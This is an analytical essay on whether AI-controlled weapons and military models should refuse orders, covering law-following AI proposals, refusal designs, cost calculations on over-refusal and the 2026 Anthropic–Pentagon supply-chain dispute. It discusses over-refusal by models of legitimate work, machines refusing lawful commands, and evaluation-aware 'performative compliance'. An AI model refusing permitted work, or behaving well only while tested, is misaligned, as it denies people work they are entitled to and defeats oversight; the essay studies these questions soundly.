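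Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this approach is out of date, because current models can read statutes and cases directly. They expect future agents to find the relevant law, keep up with changes to it and consult lawyers in hard cases. More than forty scholars in law, computer science and related fields attended a workshop on the idea, described in the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

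A drone that follows the law would refuse the market order and carry out the courier and house orders. Traditionalists ask roughly the same of an officer. This leaves open whether a machine should also object to an order on moral grounds.

The proposal is incomplete for orders whose legality lawyers disagree about, because consulting a lawyer doesn't resolve the dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel and most outside experts disagreed about the boat strikes, for example. An agent that treated the government's own opinion as the law would have helped with the strikes, but one that followed the outside experts would have defied an elected president on a question no court had settled.

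Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that legislators could place duties on AI agents, but questions whether engineers could make the agents keep them. An agent that follows the letter of the law may defeat its purpose. For example, if a rule required a lawyer to review any strike expected to kill more than five civilians, an agent might propose two strikes expected to kill four each. An agent that follows the spirit of the law has to work out what each rule is for, and Hernandez Delgado thinks this brings back the disputes about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid.

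Hernandez Delgado also warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law while people are testing it and stops when they watch less closely. The warning is based on experiments in which capable models behaved differently when they could tell they were being evaluated. The problem isn't specific to law, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that agents won't follow the law by default. A clean test record therefore wouldn't be enough to show that a weapon would obey the law in use. Hernandez Delgado wants monitoring to continue after deployment, with the power to restrict what the system can do.

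### Should robots refuse?

Grimal and Pollard argue that future military robots should refuse orders in more circumstances than most soldiers do. Their design puts each order through four stages.

1. The system authenticates the order.
2. It checks that the target is military, that the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive, and that the attackers have taken all practicable precautions. It repeats these checks continuously, so it could catch the depot that the enemy empties after the order has gone out.
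3. It compares the order with other treaties, the customs of war and the army's own rules of engagement, which are often stricter than the law.
4. It follows the order or refuses it.

A refusal can be *passive*, *active* or *preventative*. In a passive refusal, the system tells the commander what it has found and lets them give a similar order again. In an active refusal, it rejects the order at once but will still accept similar ones. In a preventative refusal, it rejects the order and blocks similar ones. Passive refusal is close to the advice a soldier gives about an unwise order. Preventative refusal goes further than a soldier can, because a soldier who refuses can't stop the commander from asking someone else.

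Grimal and Pollard think a machine should work "as though it was a military lawyer", which most soldiers are not. Unlike a soldier, it also has no career or family to fear for. They think it should even reject a lawful order if the commander's motive was revenge or fear. This seems to go too far, because a commander who hates the courier may still be right to strike him.

Grimal and Pollard's case is stronger for honest mistakes. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. They suggest that a system like theirs might have detected the airliner's identification signal and stopped the missile, which would not have required anyone on the ship to disobey an order.

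They also consider a robot soldier ordered to get information "by any means necessary". It should ask what the phrase means. If it can't ask, it should assume the phrase covers only lawful means, and so refuse to torture. If official doctrine permits the torture, as American legal memoranda did under George W. Bush, the robot should still refuse, because doctrine may interpret a treaty but not weaken it. This answer is clearer than the law-following proposal's, but a defence ministry would have to buy a weapon that could refuse orders the ministry's own lawyers had approved.

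For a nuclear launch, Grimal and Pollard recommend only passive refusal. They doubt that states would accept anything stronger, and they expect people to keep making strategic decisions. A warning might stop a launch order that was corrupted or sent in error, but not one that a president meant and was willing to repeat.

Countries would probably build the stages differently. Grimal and Pollard describe American, British and Philippine practice on disobedience as narrow, and German and Congolese practice as wide because it also covers human dignity or morals. An American drone and a German drone in the same coalition could therefore respond differently to the same order.

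### Why legal rules are hard for a machine to follow

In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, an interviewer asked Briggs whether the way soldiers handle illegal orders could be a model for robots. He replied that much of the public interest in robot ethics began with Georgia Tech researcher Ronald Arkin. Arkin had argued that robotic weapons might follow the laws of war more consistently than soldiers, because the weapons wouldn't feel anger or fear.

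Schieman (2022), who teaches at West Point, answers Arkin in *LAWS and the Law*. He says people underestimate how hard it is to follow a law because they do it so easily themselves, and he identifies three difficulties.

Some legal rules give a specific instruction for a specific situation, while others state a broad principle. Some command and others only permit. Different kinds of rules may need different software.

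The rules also use vague words. Additional Protocol I requires forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Depending on how one interprets "reasonable", this rule can be strict or require almost nothing.

Finally, a machine has to reason about many rules together, which Schieman calls the problem of global reasoning. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination in wartime, though a reader might not guess that reading from the text alone.

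Language models have since weakened part of this argument. A model trained on the legal commentaries can probably report how lawyers interpret the Hague rule, but it is less clear whether it can determine what precautions are reasonable over a particular village on a given night.

Schieman also considers the reply that a weapon needn't follow the law so long as its behaviour complies with it. He is partly sympathetic, but points out that a model trained on examples of lawful attacks learns only something that resembles the rules behind them. One rule might forbid targeting civilians in all circumstances, and another might forbid it unless the target is valuable enough. If the training examples include no valuable civilian target, both rules fit the examples equally well, and nobody can tell which one the model has learned until such a target appears.

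### One unlawful order in a thousand

Two illustrative calculations, with invented numbers, show why refusal is a poor response to most doubts.

Suppose that 1 order in 1,000 is unlawful, and that a system flags 95% of unlawful orders and 2% of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it would flag 95 of the 100 unlawful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 lawful ones. If it refused every order it flagged, only 95 of its 2,093 refusals, or about 4.5%, would be correct, even though the system looks very accurate. Several public models wrongly refused far more than 2% of the veterans' deliberately difficult queries.

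Now suppose that obeying an unlawful order does 1,000 units of harm, refusing a lawful one does 50, and a query that settles the matter costs 5. If the probability that an order is unlawful is *p*, the expected costs are:

- obey: 1,000*p*
- refuse: 50(1 − *p*)
- ask: 5

Asking has a lower expected loss than obeying when *p* is above 0.5%, and a lower expected loss than refusing when *p* is below 90%. The system should therefore obey if it is nearly sure that an order is lawful, refuse if it is nearly sure that the order is unlawful, and ask in between. If it can't ask, it should refuse when 1,000*p* exceeds 50(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 4.8%.

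A typical flagged order has a 4.5% chance of being unlawful, just below that threshold. So a system that couldn't ask would do slightly better by ignoring its flags, as the totals for 100,000 orders show.

| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Obey every order | 100,000 |
| Refuse every flagged order | 104,900 |
| Ask about every flagged order | 15,465 |

The ranking depends on the invented harm values. If obeying an unlawful order did 100,000 units of harm, as a massacre might, the threshold for refusing without a query would fall to about 0.05%. A flag is also a crude signal. The market order should come out far above 90%, and the system should refuse it without asking anyone.

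If the courier escapes while the drone waits for an answer, asking is nearly as bad as refusing. Once the penalty for asking reaches about 48 units, asking is not the best choice at any probability.

### When the question goes back to the commander

The calculation assumes that a query will resolve doubt about an order, but it may not if the query goes to the person who gave the order. A commander who has deliberately ordered a crime will confirm the order, much as the person in the robot demonstration promised to catch the robot.

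Suppose the system asks the commander about a flagged order and obeys if he confirms it. If he confirms every order, asking adds 5 units of loss and prevents nothing. Asking is then the worst option, with an expected loss of about 50, compared with 48 for refusing and 45 for obeying without asking. It is better than obeying without asking only if he withdraws more than about one in nine of the unlawful orders.

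The commander may well withdraw that many orders, because some unlawful orders are mistakes. He is the right person to ask about a mistyped coordinate or an ambiguous phrase. Walker-Munro notes that Australian service members must seek clarification of an ambiguous order and, if they can't get it, must follow the law of armed conflict.

The commander shouldn't be the only judge of disputed facts or of his own order's legality. Walker-Munro recommends checking an autonomous system's reports against other sources, such as satellites or people on the ground. A weapon could check the commander's claims in the same way, for example by using a second camera when he says the market is empty. It could refer legal doubts to a military lawyer or to a commander who isn't involved in the operation, though the lawyer would be a weak check if the person who gave the order could dismiss him.

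When 21 out of 22 queries are false alarms, even an honest and independent person may get into the habit of approving them without reading them.

The wording of the question also matters. If the commander says "clear the road" with a bus behind the courier, a system that asked whether to hit the bus as well would be offering to commit a war crime. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) presents a method for clarifying commands that are both ambiguous and morally problematic. People in an experiment rated a robot that used it as more intelligent. According to the paper, a robot may need to simulate possible interpretations and check that they are permissible before mentioning them. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) treat the wording of a refusal as a separate problem from deciding when to refuse.

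### Refusals that an enemy provokes

An enemy who knows what makes a weapon refuse an order can create those conditions. Fighters could paint a red cross on an ammunition truck, or park it beside a school. The law of war prohibits misusing the red cross, but people who expect to gain from it may do it anyway. Schieman describes a similar tactic in recent counter-insurgencies, where fighters used unmarked civilian vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence from the scene of an attack. Rules of engagement often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles, even some that seemed to be giving medical care.

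Tricks like these work on soldiers too, but soldiers differ and can warn one another. Weapons running the same software may all respond the same way, so a disguise that works once could work against the whole fleet until someone changes the software.

The enemy doesn't need to make the system refuse orders. If disguises raised the share of lawful orders that the system flags from 2% to 20%, it would flag about 20,000 of the 100,000 orders, and fewer than one flag in 200 would be right. At 5 units a query, querying them all would cost slightly more than obeying every order. A commander would then have good reason to switch off the checks, and they would no longer stop the market order.

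Letting the commander answer specific flags with evidence would be safer. If he has footage of fighters loading shells into a truck marked with a red cross, the system can consider it, and the strike may be lawful. If he has only a suspicion, the weapon should hold its fire, as a human crew should. Some disguised trucks will get through as a result, as they already do when soldiers obey the law.

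## Can a machine object to a lawful order or withdraw from it?

A drone that followed only the law would carry out the house order. A human crew can tell the commander that killing two sleeping children is wrong, ask to be excused, and sometimes leave the service. A machine can do something like the first two, by displaying a moral objection on the commander's screen or by declining the strike and handing the controls to a person. It has no post to resign from, but the company that built it can withdraw it.

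Slavkovik and colleagues include "conscientious objection" among their examples of machines that don't comply. In that example, an assistant refuses to prepare and send phishing emails because doing so is immoral. Phishing is also a crime in many countries, so the example doesn't separate the moral objection from the legal one. Their example of a household robot that refuses to bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic separates them better. The request is lawful and the harm may be real, but many people would say the decision belongs to the owner. The house order is harder because the harm falls on two children who have no say in it.

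### An objection that costs nothing

A crew that objects risks the commander's goodwill and perhaps a promotion, so he can infer that they mean it. A machine risks nothing by objecting. If it objects to every strike likely to kill a child, the commander learns from its objection to the house order only that children will probably die, which he already knows.

An objection is more useful if it contains new information. Suppose the drone's records show that the enemy commander drives away alone at seven every morning. A message proposing to strike the car instead gives the drone's commander a way to avoid the moral problem, and he can judge the proposal whether or not the machine is sincere. Designers could also limit a system to objecting to, say, one strike in fifty. The commander would then know that the machine ranked each strike it objected to among the worst.

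Nobody has shown that present machines have a conscience to protect, so a machine has little reason to withdraw just to avoid taking part in something immoral, though that may matter to the people who built it. But a machine's handover, unlike a human resignation, puts a person back in charge of the decision. If the drone passes the house order to a crew, they can fire, object or ask to be excused. If no crew is free before the target wakes and leaves, the handover has the same effect as a refusal.

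### When every copy declines

When one human crew asks to be excused, the commander can usually find another. The table uses invented numbers to compare human crews with copies of a single model. It assumes that each crew and each copy has an even chance of declining the house order, but that the crews decide independently while the copies all respond alike.

| Available | Chance that at least one human crew is willing | Chance that at least one copy is willing |
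|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50% |

Human crews share training and talk to one another, so their decisions aren't fully independent. Copies of a model, for their part, don't always respond the same way. Grok 4.1 Fast answered far fewer of the veterans' military queries when it reasoned first, so a commander whose order was refused might change a setting or reword the order until a copy complied. Blocking similar orders after the first refusal would prevent this but would also make a mistaken refusal much harder to correct.

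Scattered human refusals rarely stop a policy, though commanders can learn from them that something is wrong with it. Rumoured resignations by dozens of officers under President Clinton alarmed Kohn, but each officer would have had to decide to go. If copies of an AI system respond alike, a developer could cause a much larger refusal with one design choice or update, perhaps without intending to.

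Using a model that never declines has equally broad effects, because an army that replaces its crews with one also loses the few that would have refused a terrible order.

Braver would let officers refuse a lawful order if the profession would agree that it was flagrantly unethical. Such agreement is evidence that the order is wrong partly because many people have thought about the matter separately. If a thousand copies of a model classify an order as unethical, their agreement counts as only one opinion because their judgments aren't independent.

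### The soldier who doesn't shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the law better than soldiers do. They define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, such as a drone that circles a battlefield and fires at whatever its software identifies as a target.

1. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets, but never requires it.
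2. A soldier can therefore hold fire when shooting would be lawful, whether from pity, principle or whim.
3. This freedom is part of human dignity. It lets the soldier remain the author of his own acts, and it lets the person in his sights hope to live.
4. An autonomous weapon has no such freedom, so it would tend to use all the force the law allows against every lawful target.
5. Using such weapons without human control therefore conflicts with human dignity and with the humanitarian purpose of the law of war, even if the weapons never break a rule.

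Shany and Shereshevsky take their main illustration from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, by way of the philosopher Michael Walzer. Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier running along the top of a trench and didn't shoot, partly because the man was holding up his trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky think arguments from compassion capture something important, but they base their own case on the ability to choose, because soldiers also feel anger and cruelty. They also quote Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who wrote that autonomous weapons would remove the moments when someone thinks "it's lawful, but it's awful". The drone crew's reaction to the house order is one such moment.

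The first step is true of the law of war but not of military orders. The law of war leaves the commander free to spare the house, but once he has ordered the strike, American military law requires the crew to fire. Orwell doesn't mention any order to shoot that particular man. The argument is therefore strongest for a weapon sent out to attack anything that fits a description, because a soldier on the same mission would make many choices of his own. It is weaker for a drone that a commander sends against one house, because he has already chosen whether to spare the people in it. Replacing the crew with a machine removes their chance to object to his choice.

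The third step relies heavily on the idea that the outcome should remain open. A programmer could keep it open by making the weapon spare one lawful target in a hundred at random. That would give each target some hope, but it hardly seems to restore anyone's dignity. Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that a random result isn't a choice, but they also say that a human whim is enough, and it isn't obvious why a whim should be worth so much more than a random number. The target's hope also depends on what he believes, and a man asleep in a house doesn't know whether a crew or a program controls the drone above him.

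They concede that autonomous weapons might reduce suffering so much that it outweighs their objection. They say the argument sets a higher standard for such weapons, but they don't say how high. If human crews would spare 20 out of 1,000 lawful targets but mistakenly kill 50 civilians whom the weapon would not, replacing the crews would mean 20 more deaths among lawful targets and 50 fewer among civilians. Someone who still preferred the crews would have to think that having humans make the choice was worth 30 more deaths overall.

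Their second concession is that their point about the law's permissions would weaken if a weapon could hold its fire when the law allowed it to shoot. They are less sure whether their point about choice would also weaken, because a weapon programmed to show mercy would still be following its program. They also see few signs that states plan to build such weapons, and they warn that a machine that imitated human restraint might also imitate human fear and hatred.

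Shany and Shereshevsky don't extend the argument to decision-support systems, because a person can still reject the system's recommendation. For them, a *formal* ability to choose is enough, and they point out that courts hold soldiers responsible for crimes committed under heavy pressure. This is a low standard, because an officer who approves every suggested target within seconds still meets it, while doing little to protect the people in a targeted house. Shany and Shereshevsky say that nobody has thoroughly studied how far soldiers defer to such systems. In one experiment they cite, members of the public trusted people over AI when both were highly trained, but AI over people when both were poorly trained.

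Shany and Shereshevsky find no explicit rule in the law of war that requires a human to control each attack, but they see more support for such a requirement in human rights law. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was a member, said that states should not put autonomous weapons into operation unless their use conforms with the right to life. They accept that states may not agree that this creates a duty to keep a human in control.

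### Does a refusal take the choice away from people?

Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they can't refuse an illegal order, which implies that a weapon able to refuse would be less objectionable. In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (2026), Arthur Holland Michel thinks such a weapon would create a new problem.

Holland Michel argues that complying with the law means being able to break it and deliberately following it instead, so preventing a person from breaking the law doesn't enable him to comply with it. If a weapon blocks every unlawful attack, the commander loses that ability and is doing "some third thing", neither following the law nor breaking it. The more closely the weapon's refusals match the law, the less the commander's own judgement matters, and the harder it becomes to meet widely accepted standards for the lawful use of autonomous weapons.

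This is hard to accept in the case of the market order. The commander who gives that order has already chosen to commit a crime, and American military law can punish him for soliciting one even if nobody carries it out. A human crew that refused to fire would block him as effectively as a weapon that refused, and nobody thinks the crew should fire to preserve his ability to comply.

The argument is more convincing when applied to commanders who come to rely on a weapon's refusals. A commander who expects the weapon to reject any target near a school may stop checking for schools himself, and then nobody would catch a school the weapon missed. A commander who has never worked without such a weapon may not know how to check.

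The argument is stronger against some responses than others. A warning that a school is nearby informs the commander and leaves the decision to him, which helps him comply deliberately. A query does the same if he has to think about the answer. A refusal he can override also leaves him a choice, though the effort of overriding it may lead him to accept bad refusals. Only a refusal he can't override removes the choice completely.

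A final refusal to fire on the market still seems right, even though letting the commander override it would preserve his agency, because the people in the market would bear the risk. A final refusal of the house order wouldn't protect the law, since the strike is lawful, and it would take away the commander's chance to spare the children, which is the kind of choice that Shany and Shereshevsky value. Someone who thinks the strike is seriously wrong could reply that a final refusal would at least keep the children alive. But a warning or a handover leaves the choice with the commander and gives him a reason to spare them.

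### Whose morality would the machine apply?

A machine that objects to the house order on moral grounds needs a standard, and someone has to choose it. The table shows how four possible standards would probably apply to that order.

| Whose standard? | Likely response to the house order | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's | Whatever the operator would do | The operator can already object without the machine's help |
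| The state's | Obey, unless the state's own rules are stricter than the law | The state's own officer gave the order |
| The military profession's | Obey, because officers disagree about the strike | It gives little guidance on cases that officers haven't discussed |
| The developer's | Depends on how the company trained the model | Neither voters nor soldiers chose the company |

The state's standard could restrain a commander who was angry or in a hurry. For example, a government could decide in peacetime that its drones will not strike a house where children are asleep unless a general approves. But this is a rule of engagement, so a drone that followed it would be obeying a higher order rather than objecting to a lawful one.

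The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for their general-purpose models, though neither company wrote them for weapons. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, issued in January 2026, lets Claude voice disagreement and decline tasks that it judges sufficiently unethical, as a conscientious objector would, but rules out deception and sabotage as forms of protest. Milburn similarly accepts open refusal and rejects deliberate delay. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks instructions in a chain of command. It bars models from making themselves enforcers of law or morality, though they must still refuse some harmful requests. Anthropic's rules therefore leave more room than OpenAI's for a model's own moral judgement.

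### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and Anthropic went to court over who may set limits on a military model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The terms permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to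 put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits on different grounds. He said Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, an objection that resembles an officer's advice that a plan is unwise. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". This is an objection to conduct that may be lawful but wrong. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

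He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, the equivalent of a person offering to leave quietly. Hegseth met him on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and bar it from defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits, which would have stopped it from withdrawing.

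Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. The department later formally designated it as one under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
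|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Whose conduct can create the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The department, by 2–1 |
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing it. She accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers, but said it had gone much further. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Washington court treated its case as different from hers, without rejecting her reasoning, because the second law defines the risk more broadly.

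The courts also emphasized different ways of restricting a model. Lin described the usage policy as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly how the department used Claude Gov. The Washington majority was more concerned about training. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department considered necessary. According to Mondaq, the majority thought training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery.

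The evidence that Claude had declined lawful military work is mixed. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the appeal record describes refusals of government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. It doesn't say how common they were, and it presents Claude Gov as Anthropic's way of handling more of this work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California discusses refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the commercial version, and says Anthropic worked promptly to fix them. It found that, outside the contract dispute, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. The general worry about refusals is still reasonable, because the commercial Claude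 4.5 Opus failed to answer most of the veterans' legitimate queries and an officer can't plan around a model that might decline.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority said the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". On that reading, a supplier that openly builds limits into a model can fall under the same definition as one that secretly sabotages it. In the debate about officers, Milburn and Braver treat the difference between open and secret resistance as crucial, because a superior can answer an open refusal.

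Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

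On the same day, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions would be much broader than the two limits Lin found Anthropic had insisted on. Michael also said the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities", although it had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

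### What "any lawful use" covers

A supplier that accepts an "any lawful use" term gives up its right to object to any lawful order, including immoral ones such as the house order.

The best argument for the term is democratic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, says in a statement that a company can criticize the government or decline its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Kohn says much the same about officers. The argument is stronger against a company, because an officer has sworn to defend the Constitution and can face a court-martial, while a company answers mainly to its owners and customers.

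But a company that restricts its product isn't disobeying anyone. The department can buy a different model, and Hegseth said it had many suppliers to choose from. Anthropic's limits would amount to a veto only if the department couldn't replace Claude, or couldn't replace it quickly enough during a war. The second possibility is a good reason to settle the terms before the army depends on the model.

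The term "any lawful use" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. If the government's own lawyers decide, a supplier would have to support any use they cleared, including the boat strikes, no matter how many outside experts considered them illegal.

Signing the contract doesn't change how the model behaves either. A model may still decline a lawful request because of its training, so the supplier would have to remove those refusals or risk breaking its promise. It could keep the refusal of the market order, which isn't a lawful use. But a supplier that fears losing a contract over false refusals may train the model to refuse as little as possible, and that could remove the refusal of the market order too.

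The term seems to allow a warning, because a model that states a moral objection and then completes the task hasn't denied anyone a lawful use. The model would then be in the position of Kohn's officer, who may argue against an order but must carry it out if it is lawful. The term binds the supplier, not the soldiers, so a human crew could still object to the house order or ask to be excused.

Anthropic's two limits would not have stopped that strike either. A human crew would fire the missile, so the strike isn't autonomous warfare, and it involves no surveillance of Americans. Under either side's terms, the commander could have used Claude to help plan it.
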